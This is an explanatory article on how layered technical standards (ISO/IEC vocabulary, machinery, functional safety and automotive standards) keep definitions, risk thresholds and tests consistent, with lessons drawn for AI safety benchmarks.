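# How layered AI safety standards can keep definitions, risk thresholds and tests consistent

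## What standards are and how one document binds another

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A recognised body approves it once its members reach consensus. The two bodies that matter most here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards for artificial intelligence through a joint committee called SC 42. Some AI safety standards define terms, some give companies guidance on managing risk, and others set requirements for a system or describe how to test it. Developers, buyers and regulators use these documents together, in layers, and the layers support one another only if a word such as "safety" means the same thing in each.

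Suppose two laboratories send the same 1,000 dangerous requests to the same chatbot. It refuses 900 and answers 100, and 8 of those answers contain information that would help somebody do harm. One laboratory defines safety as refusing dangerous requests, so it reports a failure rate of 10%. The other defines it as giving no usable help, so it reports 0.8%. For a buyer whose contract allows a failure rate of up to 1%, the chatbot would fail the first test and pass the second. Both laboratories counted correctly, and testing another thousand requests would not resolve the disagreement, because nobody had fixed a definition of safety.

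Real results vary at least as widely. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), a study of the standard question sets that researchers use to compare models, cites a model whose refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across benchmarks of over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. Differing definitions probably explain only part of this range, because benchmarks also differ in their prompts and in the AI "judge" that grades the answers. The study also cites an experiment in which starting an answer with an apology shifted a judge's preferences by up to 98%.

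Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates (the share of attempts to get past a model's safeguards that succeed) are between different quantities, or rely on numbers that are poor measures of the named property. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an example in which the word "safety" itself is ambiguous. OpenAI's GPT-5 writes far better than its predecessor GPT-2, but an assessor may judge it less safe because it can produce a weapon design and GPT-2 cannot. A laboratory that measures what models can do would rate GPT-2 as safer, while one that measures what they decline to do would probably favor GPT-5.

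### Kinds of standard

*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) sorts technical standards into specifications, test methods, practices, guidelines and definitions. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) borrows a scheme that sorts them by purpose, separating standards for running an organisation from standards for testing a product. Safety relies mainly on four kinds of standard. Most of the comparisons below come from robotics, an older field.

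| Kind | What it fixes | Example outside AI | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary standard | The meaning of terms | ISO 8373, robotics vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989, AI concepts and terminology |
| Management-system standard | How an organisation runs a process | ISO 9001, quality management | ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems |
| Product requirement standard | What a product must do or be | ISO 13482, safety of personal care robots | UL 4600, evaluation of autonomous products |
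| Test standard | How to produce a result | ISO/TR 23482-1, safety tests for robots under ISO 13482 | ISO/IEC TS 25058, quality measures for AI systems |

The robotics documents are closely linked. ISO 8373 supplies terms, ISO 13482 sets requirements for a class of robot, and ISO/TR 23482-1 describes tests for those requirements. The AI documents are more loosely linked. UL 4600 requires the maker of a self-driving vehicle to provide a structured safety argument with evidence, but sets no pass marks for vehicle performance. The quality documents are more closly connected, since ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems* applies quality models defined in a separate document, ISO/IEC 25059. ISO/IEC 42001 governs the company rather than the product, so a developer could comply fully and still release a model that fails a given safety test.

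Most AI safety tests are not in this table. They are benchmarks, which Winfield and Studley describe as informal standards. A research community writes and adopts them without the drafting rules, balloting and review of a standards body. The writer of a benchmark does not have to use a vocabulary standard's definition of "harm", or define the word at all.

### How one document constrains another

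Most standards depend on other standards. *AI Standardisation Landscape* (Nativi and De Nigris, 2021), a survey for the European Commission, found nearly 140 specifications dealing with AI and noted that a developer who picks one often finds that it requires compliance with others. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, encourages this structure. It advises committees to keep each specialised standard to its own subject and to refer to broader standards for everything else. Basic safety standards cover general concepts and principles, group safety standards cover families of products, and product safety standards cover one product or family within a single committee's scope. The type-A, type-B and type-C standards of machinery safety follow the same pattern.

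Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the drafting rules for ISO and IEC committees, distinguishes two kinds of reference, only one of which is binding. A normative reference makes some or all of the cited document's content a requirement of the citing document. For example, if a test standard cites a vocabulary normatively for its terms, a laboratory that uses those terms differently departs from the test standard itself. An informative reference only points the reader to useful material. Guide 51 has no normative references. Its bibliography lists 34 documents, including ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment, but following the guide does not require complying with any of them.

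References can also be dated or undated. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 22989:2022", ties the citing document to that edition, even if the committee later publishes a new one. An undated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 22989", means the latest edition, including any amendments. Under the Directives, a committee must date any reference to a particular clause or table, because clause numbers can change when a text is revised.

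The choice between dated and undated references matters for AI because the vocabulary is still growing. ISO/IEC's draft amendment *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) adds entries for generative AI. DIN, the German standards body, reports in its project notice *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* that work on a second amendment began in October 2025. A test standard with a dated reference keeps its meaning but misses the new terms. An undated reference brings them in, but it also means that the test standard's meaning can change without a vote by the committee that wrote it.

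Within a document, how binding a sentence is depends on its verb. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity must meet, while "should" marks a recommendation, which they may decline. Under Guide 51, committees *shall* consider reasonably foreseeable misuse of a product, but a safety standard only *should* specify how to verify that a product meets its requirements. A committee could therefore publish safety requirements without a way to test them and still comply with the guide.

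A company cannot conform to a Technical Report in the way that it conforms to a standard, because the Directives do not allow Technical Reports to contain requirements. ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a Technical Report, and the robot test methods in the table above have the same status.

Finally, the Directives require a committee to write each definition so that it can replace the term in a sentence. Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", so "the supplier shall list each hazard" becomes "the supplier shall list each potential source of harm", and the sentence still works. The definition "anything dangerous, which suppliers must report" would fail because it breaks the grammar and adds a requirement, which the Directives forbid in definitions.

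This substitution rule also shows which definitions depend on others. The draft amendment defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system", and both "model" and "AI system" have their own entries. A committee that revises either entry also changes the meaning of "AI model", even if it leaves the wording of that definition unchanged.

### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

Guide 51 builds its definition of safety from simpler terms. Harm covers injuries to people and damage to their health, and also damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Tolerable risk is the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

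After substitution, the last phrase means that a product is safe when no combination of likelihood and severity of injury or damage exceeds what society currently accepts in that context. The definition contains no number, so somebody has to supply one. ISO/IEC ask each committee to decide whether the committee itself assesses the risk, for specific and known hazards, or the manufacturer who reads the standard does, for hazards that the manufacturer identifies.

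The word "combination" also leaves open how to weigh probability against severity. One hazard might have a 1-in-10 chance of causing a harm of size 1, and another a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a harm of size 100. An assessor who multiplies probability by severity gets 0.1 for both. An assessor who gives extra weight to severe outcomes ranks the rarer hazard higher, and both assessors have followed the definition.

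Other official definitions are also in use. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines *safety* as "freedom from unacceptable risk to the outside" from the units under consideration. By that definition, a battery that burns out and damages only itself could count as safe, while under Guide 51 the battery is arguably property and its loss a harm. According to a note to the entry, the meaning changes again in compounds such as "functional safety". The first edition of Guide 51, published by ISO/IEC in 1990, defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". This differs from the 2014 edition more in wording than in substance, since the 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) says it set its own definitions of risk, hazard and harm in its *Risk Lexicon* because multiple definitions exist.

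Guide 51 also warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, although some risk always remains. ISO and IEC therefore recommend naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". By the same reasoning, a benchmark that counts refusals would be better named a refusal benchmark than a safety benchmark.

### Conformity assessment

Conformity assessment shows that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. A supplier can do it and declare the result, a customer can do it before buying, or an independent body can do it and issue a certificate, which is called certification. Standards are voluntary by default, but a contract can require compliance, and as Fort notes, their contents can become binding when policymakers cite them in regulation. European law has a milder mechanism, the harmonised standard. Companies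 may ignore it, but those that follow it gain a legal presumption of conformity. In every case the assessor checks against the requirement as written. If the requirement uses a word loosely, the certificate is just as imprecise, and a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell.

### From a defined term to a test result

A note in Guide 51 advises committees to state a braking requirement as performance, such as a stopping distance of x metres for a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h, rather than describe the brake's design. The worked example that follows is based on this note, but its figures are invented.

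The defined term at the top is harm, which includes injury to a person in the machine's path. The committee derives from it the requirement that the brakes shall stop the machine before it reaches a person whom the driver has seen 6 metres ahead. An acceptance criterion, the result a test must give for the machine to pass, makes this measurable: the stopping distance from 20 km/h shall not exceed 6 metres. A laboratory follows the test procedure to obtain the figure. The technician loads the machine to its rated maximum, drives it at 20 km/h over dry, level concrete, applies the brakes at a painted line and measures from the line to the point where the front edge comes to rest. The technician reports the longest distance from five runs, which is 5.4 metres, so the machine passes.

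In the requirement, stopping distance starts where the driver sees the person, but in the procedure it starts where the brakes go on. At 20 km/h, a driver who needs one second to react travels about 5.6 metres before braking and 11 metres in all. The machine therefore hits the person, even though the laboratory measured accurately and the certificate is in order. A single definition of "stopping distance", cited normatively in both the criterion and the procedure, would have prevented this.

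Other links can fail in the same way. A machine might stop in 5.2 metres on four runs and 6.6 metres on the fifth. It passes if "stopping distance" means the average, about 5.5 metres, and fails if it means the longest. The committee for the brakes might also read "harm" as injury alone and reward the hardest possible braking, although a sudden stop may throw a load off the forks and wreck the load. Under Guide 51, property damage counts as harm too, so the requirement would need to limit how sharply the machine may slow down, and the machine that passed might now fail.

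The two laboratories with the chatbot disagreed because of the same kind of link, but theirs is harder to spot than the painted line, whose position anyone can check. The definition of a "harmful response" often sits in the instructions to a human or AI judge, several documents away from the risk threshold, the level of risk or capability at which a developer must act or stop. If the threshold concerns usable help and the judge marks every answer that is not a refusal as harmful, the developer compares 10% with a limit written for a quantity that is 0.8%. The opposite mismatch is worse, since it can let through a model that exceeds the threshold.

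People who write standards disagree about which part of such a chain to write first. Committees for machinery and for functional safety (the discipline of making protective control systems reliable) settled definitions and general principles first, then wrote tests to fit them. The European Union defines its main terms in legislation and asks standards bodies to work within those definitions. Several AI institutes and developers prefer to start with tests and define terms once the results show what needs defining.

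## Definitions before tests: how machinery safety standards are ordered

Machinery safety standards put definitions before tests. The general standard ISO 12100 defines the main terms and sets out a method for finding and reducing risk. Committees that write standards for particular machines have to use those terms and that method, and they choose how to check each requirement only after they have identified the hazard behind it. The argument for this order is that an inspector who measures a gap in a guard knows which injury the measurement is meant to help prevent, and a second inspector will measure the gap in the same way.

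### What ISO 12100 supplies

ISO 12100 is the type-A standard for machinery. ISO is revising the current edition, which dates from 2010. The second draft of the revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health". Like the 2010 edition, the draft does not cover damage to property or the environment, so the wrecked load in the braking example would not count as harm. Guide 51 defines harm differently, but a committee writing a machine standard knows which definition applies because it has to cite ISO 12100.

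The 2010 edition also distinguishes relevant hazards, which are all those present on a machine, from significant hazards, which need specific action from the designer. A hot motor casing that nobody can touch might be relevant but not significant.

The method is a loop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a Technical Report numbered ISO/TR 22100-1, explains how the three levels of standard fit together and lists the designer's actions in order:

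1. Determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse.
2. Identify the hazards and the situations in which they could hurt somebody.
3. Estimate the risk in each situation.
4. Decide whether the risk needs reducing.
5. Eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk.

The designer then repeats the steps, because a protective measure can create a new hazard, such as a heavy guard that can crush fingers when it closes. The estimates in step 3 are often rough. The probability of harm, for instance, depends on how often people come near the hazard, how likely a dangerous event is and whether a person could get out of the way. In the draft, ISO advises designers to put their resources into reducing risk rather than estimating it with great precision.

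Step 5 follows its own order, called the three-step method. Designers first look for an inherently safe design, which removes or reduces the hazard. If that is not practicable, they add safeguards such as guards and interlocks. They address any remaining risk with information for use, such as warnings and instructions. A warning label cannot replace a guard that the designer could have fitted. ISO uses this order because a safe design tends to stay safe, whereas safeguards can fail, workers can defeat them, and people may not follow instructions.

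### What type-B and type-C standards add

A type-B standard deals with one subject that comes up on many machines. Type-B1 standards cover safety aspects such as distances, surface temperature and noise, while type-B2 standards cover safeguards such as guards and two-hand controls. The same arm can reach into a saw, a press or a mixer, so it makes sense for one committee to work out how far it reaches and for other committees to cite the result.

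A type-C standard covers one machine, or a group of machines with similar uses and hazards. It should deal with all their significant hazards, by citing type-B standards or by setting its own requirements. ISO expects each level to add detail to the one above, and a type-C standard that only required manufacturers to reduce risk adequately would add nothing to ISO 12100.

### Rules for the people who write the standards

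ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2012), known as Guide 78, sets the drafting rules for committees. They must work in a fixed order: define the scope, identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, set objectives for reducing them, write the requirements and, finally, establish how to verify each requirement.

The finished type-C standard must contain:

- the scope, including the limits of the machine;
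- the significant hazards;
- requirements that add detail to ISO 12100;
- the means of verifying those requirements;
- information for use.

It must also cite ISO 12100 as a normative reference and state that the terms and definitions in ISO 12100 apply. Like Guide 51, ISO advises committees to avoid the word "safety" when naming new devices, so a "safety light curtain" becomes an "active optoelectronic protective device".

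If there are only a few significant hazards, the committee can list them in the scope. Otherwise it lists them in an annex, arranged by danger zone. The annex should give the clause that deals with each hazard. The scope must name any significant hazard that the standard leaves out, so readers can see which hazards the committee considered but did not address. AI benchmarks rarely give this information in this form.

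Guide 78 turns Guide 51's recommendation on verification into a rule. Every requirement must have a verification method unless the method is self-evident. The committee can choose a test, a measurement or a calculation, or another method such as visual inspection if those are unsuitable. It must describe the method precisely enough for results to be reproducible. If several tests exist for one requirement, it must say which to use.

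Although verification comes last, it affects the earlier stages. Committees must word requirements precisely enough that someone can verify them, and they should avoid subjective words unless the standard defines them or they fit the method of verification. A committee that cannot think of a way to verify a requirement may have to rewrite it.

The order between levels is also somewhat flexible. ISO wants type-B standards to come first "where possible". If a type-C committee needs a general requirement that doesn't exist yet, it writes one in an annex, which it can withdraw once a type-B standard exists. ISO also tells committees to consider a new type-B standard when the same requirement suits more than one kind of machine, so some general standards develop from machine-specific ones.

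*Safety of machinery* (CEN Guide 414, 2017) is the European Committee for Standardization's version of these rules. Most of the text matches Guide 78, including the duty to use the terms in ISO 12100. The main addition is a link to the law. ISO 12100 starts from hazards, but the European Machinery Directive starts from a list of essential requirements, so CEN provides a table relating the two and a template for showing which legal requirements a standard supports.

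### How a manufacturer uses the three levels

Manufacturers read the documents in the opposite order. ISO/TR 22100-1 advises them to look first for a type-C standard for their machine, then check that its scope fits and it covers every significant hazard. If it does, they apply its measures and need not estimate those risks again, because the committee has already done so. If it covers only part of the machine, they use ISO 12100 and suitable type-B standards for the rest. If no type-C standard exists, they use ISO 12100 and type-B standards for the whole machine. In every case they document what they did.

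A manufacturer that follows a type-C standard still has to do some risk assessment. For example, it has to check whether a new model has a feature, such as a robot arm, that the committee behind the standard did not consider.

### From a hazard to a measured gap

Suppose a woodworking machine has a rotating cutter that comes within 60 mm of where a guard could go. The machine is invented, but the distances below are real.

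The designer starts with ISO 12100. The hazard is the moving cutter, and the harm is a cut or a lost finger. In the first step of the three-step method, the designer asks whether the cutter could be placed out of reach or the gap around it made too small for a finger. Neither is feasible here, so the designer moves to the second step and chooses a fixed guard, which ISO 12100 defines as one that people can open or remove only with tools or by destroying its fixings. The operator needs to see the work, so the guard has openings.

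ISO 13857, a type-B1 standard, gives the minimum distance between an opening and the hazard behind it. The German accident insurer BG ETEM reprints the standard's table of these distances, and part of it appears here in millimetres.

| Width of opening | Distance for a slot | Distance for a square | Distance for a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 6, up to 8 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Over 8, up to 10 | 80 | 25 | 20 |
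| Over 10, up to 12 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Over 12, up to 20 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

A guard 60 mm from the cutter can have square openings 10 mm wide, which require a distance of at least 25 mm, but not slots 10 mm wide, which require at least 80 mm. The standard also defines "width" as the side of a square, the diameter of a circle or the smallest dimension of a slot. An inspector who measured the square from corner to corner would get about 14 mm, look up a required distance of 120 mm and wrongly fail the guard.

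The distances also reflect a decision about whom to protect. ISO explains that they apply to people aged 14 and over and aim to cover the 95th percentile of the population, so a few people with very long or thin fingers could still reach the cutter. ISO 13857 has separate values for openings that younger children might reach through. The committee made these decisions when it wrote the table, so an inspector measuring a machine does not have to.

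ISO 14120, a type-B2 standard, covers the design and construction of the guard. The distance table is of little use if the guard moves. A mesh that bends inwards by 40 mm when somebody leans on it leaves only 20 mm, less than the required 25 mm.

The type-C standard then applies all this to one kind of machine. ISO's *Woodworking machines* (2026), a draft for numerically controlled boring and routing machines, lists the significant hazards in an annex, as is usual. A clause for the invented machine might require a fixed guard that prevents access to the cutter and has openings that comply with clause 4.2.4.1 of ISO 13857:2019. The matching check would be to measure the openings and their distance from the cutter at its closest position, and to inspect the fixings.

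Without the words "at its closest position", one inspector could measure to the cutter at rest and another to the end of its travel, the same kind of mistake as the painted line in the braking test. Because the wording is specific, both inspectors record openings of 10 mm and a distance of 60 mm, and the guard passes. An annex to the European edition, ISO (2019), links the clause to legal requirement 1.4.3, on protective devices, so a regulator can follow the same chain.

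### When the machine standard prevails

A type-C committee may set distances that differ from those in ISO 13857. Under Guide 78, a safety standard must not contradict the basic concepts and general principles of a type-A standard, but it may deviate from specific requirements. Where a type-C standard deviates from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence for machines designed and built according to it.

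The committee for the woodworking machine could therefore allow 10 mm slots at 60 mm, perhaps because a two-hand control keeps the operator's hands away from the guard. A guard with these slots would then fail ISO 13857 but pass the machine standard. ISO requires the committee to justify the deviation carefully, but the committee keeps its justification in its files, so a buyer who reads only the published standard may never see it.

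In machinery, a specific test can be more lenient than the general standard above it, which undermines a strong version of the case for definitions first that rules this out. ISO 12100 still constrains the meaning of the words in the test and the reasoning that leads from a hazard to a protective measure. Two machines that pass their own type-C standards have both dealt with hazards in the same sense of the word, although one may leave a smaller safety margin than the other.

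The rule makes sense because machines vary widely, as ISO points out, and a single set of distances would be needlessly strict for some and too lax for others. Regulators also give the most weight to the most specific standard. According to a UK government notice (2026), following ISO 12100 alone does not give a full presumption of conformity. A type-B standard gives that presumption for the requirements it covers when a type-C standard or the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows that the type-B solution is adequate for the machine.

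A similar rule for AI would let a profile, a document that applies general standards to one class of use, set its own limit on harmful answers from a medical chatbot. But the profile could not redefine a harmful answer as any answer that is not a refusal. This rule would have prevented the disagreement between the two laboratories, even if they had used different pass marks.

The drafts of the new ISO 12100 keep the precedence rule but describe it in two ways. The introduction to the second draft allows a type-C standard to deviate from "technical provisions" of either ISO 12100 or a type-B standard. A new annex, which takes over the text of ISO/TR 22100-1, mentions only deviations from type-B standards. The introduction to the third draft, previewed by the Italian publisher Certifico in *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), has the same sentence as the second draft's introduction. "Technical provisions"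 probably excludes definitions and principles, which would agree with Guide 78, but ISO could say so more clearly.

### Objections and replies

Critics of this approach can point out that its top level changes slowly. ISO members or their European counterparts have voted down two drafts of the new ISO 12100, and voting on the third closed in September 2026. According to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an account by the machinery compliance company IBF Solutions, the European standards bodies were due to adopt the standard by 20 January 2026, a year before the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies. The catalogue entry for ISO's second draft gives a publication date of April 2027.

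Part of the delay comes from a dispute over a definition. The drafts define "tolerable risk", but the Regulation refers to "residual risk", the risk that remains after protective measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation wants the standard to match the law. A French presentation, *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), argues that one diagram in the draft could lead manufacturers to accept risks they could have reduced. IBF Solutions found the diagram unchanged in the third draft, although ISO had accepted a separate French objection about guards for moving transmission parts. Because every machine standard depends on ISO 12100, a disagreement about one of its terms can delay much other work.

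Supporters can reply that the lower levels do not have to wait. ISO's *Mobile road construction machinery* (2026), a new type-C standard for road-milling machines published in February 2026, cites the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 by date. The third draft drops "relevant hazard" as a separate term, but Guide 78 requires every type-C standard to include a sentence about hazards that are "relevant but not significant". With a dated reference, that sentence keeps its meaning. ISO has also been revising Guide 78 since April 2026, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

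This reply is only partly convincing, because an old edition may not satisfy a new law. Certifico warns that the 2010 edition does not cover all the requirements of the Machinery Regulation and that the Regulation could take effect without a type-A standard to support it. The European Commission (2026) has been carrying out a gap analysis of older standards that it might cite under the new law. It also wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

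Cost is another objection, and layering makes it worse because a reader who owns one document may not be able to interpret it without the others. The road-milling standard costs 181 Swiss francs, and a manufacturer who buys it also needs ISO 12100 and any type-B standards that it cites. Even people who only want to comment on a draft may have to pay, since DIN sells the third draft of ISO 12100 from €76.70. Free alternatives include ISO's online platform for terms and definitions, and important tables reprinted by insurers such as BG ETEM. These help people understand a requirement, but they are a poor substitute for the standard when somebody has to prove compliance, because a reprinted table can be out of date or leave out a condition.

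Novel machines may wait years for a type-C standard, because before starting work on a new technology a committee has to consider whether it is "sufficiently stable and established in the market". In the meantime, manufacturers can use ISO 12100 and the type-B standards. These provide a method and a vocabulary, which is more than most AI developers have, but no shared pass mark for the machine as a whole, so two careful manufacturers could assess the same risk and disagree about whether it is tolerable.

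The AI models that worry people most would probably fail the stability test, since developers replace them within months. Machinery committees also had the advantage of a long record of injuries when they wrote the definitions that precede their tests. ISO bases the principles in ISO 12100 on experience of how people design and use machines and of the resulting accidents. AI has no comparable record for its most severe risks.

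In the draft revision of the general standard, ISO lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" among the possible reasons for a machine to malfunction. It also tells designers to consider limits on the use of AI, such as the type of data used to train it. Designers therefore have to check for this behaviour when they assess a machine, but the entry gives no method for measuring it and no limit on how much is acceptable.

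## Numerical safety targets shared across functional safety standards

Functional safety standards set numerical limits on how often a protective system may fail. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such systems working correctly. For example, if somebody reaches into a press, a light curtain detects the hand and a controller triggers a brake to stop the machine. The main standard for these systems, IEC 61508, limits their dangerous failures per hour, and committees for chemical plants and machinery have reused its limits. Other committees wrote their own scales, and nobody has yet found a good way to apply the limits to AI.

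### How IEC 61508 reaches other standards

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. IEC (2010) intends it to help committees write standards for their own sectors, and to serve developers in sectors that have none. It is a basic safety publication, a status defined in IEC's Guide 104, which IEC (2019) describes as mandatory. According to an IEC explanation reprinted in Omron's *What Is A Basic Safety Publication?*, IEC committees have to use the first four parts of IEC 61508 whenever they write a sector standard that covers such systems. Very simple systems and those that need less reliability than the lowest level in IEC 61508 are exempt.

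This duty falls on committees, not manufacturers. According to the scope of part 4, as reproduced by the Estonian standards body EVS (2010), the requirements of IEC 61508 apply to a sector's products only if the sector committee refers to them or includes them in its own standard. The arrangement does not cover medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series.

Omron's *What Application Sector Or Subsystem Standards Based On IEC 61508 Are There?* lists the main standards based on IEC 61508, including IEC 61511 for the process industry and IEC 62061 for machinery. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, is also based on IEC 61508 (*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2025), but an ISO committee wrote it.

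### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a permitted range for the likelihood of dangerous failure. A failure is dangerous if it leaves a safety function unable to act when needed. A light curtain that stops a press for no reason, by contrast, has failed safely.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Chance of failure each time, for rarely used functions |
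|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The hourly figures apply to functions that work continuously or often. The last column is for functions that wait for an emergency, such as a valve that shuts off a chemical reactor, and IEC 61508 uses it when the emergency comes no more than once a year. At that rate, the two scales roughly agree. A valve that has to close once a year and fails 1 time in 100 fails to close in an emergency about once a century, or about 1,140 times per billion hours. This is close to the SIL 2 limit of 1,000 per billion hours on the hourly scale. A buyer still has to know which scale a supplier used for a "SIL 2" rating.

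Because the levels rest on a rate, an engineer can add up the parts of a safety function. Suppose the press needs SIL 2, and its sensor, logic unit and actuator (here, the brake and its valve) have these invented rates:

| Part | Dangerous failures per billion hours | With a cheaper actuator |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 200 | 200 |
| Logic unit | 50 | 50 |
| Actuator | 400 | 900 |
| Whole function | 650 | 1,150 |

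The function fails if any part does, so the parts' failure rates add. The first design totals 650, or one dangerous failure in about 175 years of continuous running, which is within SIL 2. With the cheaper actuator the total is 1,150, which meets only SIL 1. Every part in the second design meets the SIL 2 limit of 1,000 on its own, so a purchasing department that checked the parts one at a time would miss the problem.

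The designer could keep the cheaper actuator and fit two, either of which can stop the press. If they failed independently, and failures were found and repaired at a yearly test, both would be broken at once about 6 times per billion hours. But the same dirty oil could jam both. If 5% of failures have a shared cause like this, they add 45 per billion hours. The pair then contributes 51 instead of 900, nearly all of it from shared causes. This brings the whole function's total to 301 and returns it to SIL 2.

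A SIL requires more than a low enough failure rate. The developer must also meet design requirements, such as how well the system must detect its own faults, and follow methods meant to prevent mistakes in specification and software.

### Performance levels, a second scale for machinery

Makers of machine controls can choose between two standards. IEC 62061 uses SILs 1 to 3, while ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). ISO 13849 also covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical controls. Both scales measure dangerous failures per hour, so they convert as follows.

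| Dangerous failures per billion hours | Performance level | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | a | None |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | b | 1 |
| 1,000 to 3,000 | c | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | d | 2 |
| 10 to 100 | e | 3 |

Failure rates convert between standards more reliably than level labels do. A function with 1,150 dangerous failures per billion hours and one with 5,000 are both in SIL 1, but the first is in level c and the second in level b. If a type-C standard, the kind written for one type of machine, requires level c, an engineer can't tell whether a part is good enough from a certificate that gives only "SIL 1", but can tell from the failure rate.

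The figure alone may not be enough, because the two standards attach different conditions to it. Under ISO 13849, a single chain of parts with no self-testing can reach level c at most, however rarely it fails. The first press design's rate of 650 fits level d, but without self-testing the design would get only level c. Jones reports in *Standards delayed, but expect changes to global machine safety in coming years* that there is confusion among designers about when parts qualified on one scale can go into systems qualified on the other.

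ISO and IEC tried to merge the two standards into IEC/ISO 17305, due to take effect in 2017, but ISO's machinery safety committee cancelled the project in October 2015. Jones, who led the IEC 62061 working group, writes that the committee could not reconcile the differences by its deadline. Rockwell Automation's *Unified Safety Standard IEC/ISO 17305 Is Cancelled* also gives lack of time as the reason. Jones worked for Rockwell, so the two accounts are not independent, and neither identifies which differences were hardest to resolve. The scales already shared a unit, so the obstacles were probably the design conditions and the cost to manufacturers of changing methods they had only recently learned.

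The committees have continued to revise their standards separately. ISO published a new edition of ISO 13849-1 in 2023, and the European body CENELEC approved work on a second amendment to IEC 62061 in March 2024. The second draft of the new ISO 12100 may give ISO 13849-1 more weight than IEC 62061, because it cites ISO 13849-1 as a binding (normative) reference but does not cite IEC 62061 in the same way.

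### Why automotive levels do not convert

ISO 26262 grades the hazards of a vehicle's electronics with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, where D is the strictest. An engineer rates each hazardous event on severity of injury (S1 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation (E1 to E4), and controllability, meaning how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reprints the standard's full table of levels for each combination, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while lower totals need no ASIL.

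A steering failure at speed might be rated S3, E4 and C3, which adds up to 10 and gives ASIL D. If most drivers could still stop the car, the controllability rating would be C2 and the result ASIL C. These totals are sums of ranks, not probabilities. E4 does not mean twice as much exposure as E2, so nobody can calculate a rate from the ASIL.

ISO 26262 includes some failure rates. Lohn puts ASIL D at about 10 failures per billion hours, B and C at about 100, and A at about 1,000, but warns that treating the levels as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice. The figure for A is especially doubtful because, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard calls for a numerical evaluation of random hardware failures only at the higher levels.

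The remaining figures do not convert cleanly either. Ten failures per billion hours is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and engineers who compare the scales informally tend to pair ASIL D with SIL 3. Neither ISO nor IEC has published an official mapping. Engineers also sometimes choose a SIL by judging severity and the chance of escape, but a SIL is still a range of failure rates. An ASIL is a hazard grade that determines which design and test methods developers should use and, for some grades, which hardware target they should meet.

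Guide 104, which binds IEC's committees, probably explains part of this pattern. IEC 61511 and IEC 62061 kept the SIL scale, while the committees behind ISO 13849 and ISO 26262 belong to ISO and were free to write their own scales. In machinery, engineers could use a shared unit to translate between the results even after the merger failed. Capability thresholds, the points at which AI developers commit to stronger precautions, have no such common unit.

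### Why failure rates do not describe a learned model

The calculation for the press works because some hardware failures are random. A manufacturer that has sold 100,000 relays can estimate how many will stick in a year, even though it can't predict which ones. Software, which does not wear out, fails when particular inputs expose a mistake, and it will fail again whenever those inputs return. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, one that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove.

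Functional safety engineers had therefore stopped relying on failure rates for software long before they worked with AI. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains that they reduce software faults with non-statistical measures, such as reviews and coding rules, that become stricter at higher integrity levels. They calculate failure rates only for hardware. A SIL 2 rating for a program mostly describes how carefully it was developed.

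Those measures are hard to apply to a model that learned from data, because there may be no readable rule to review. Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle such "black box" software, and adds that statistical alternatives remain controversial for safety-related software.

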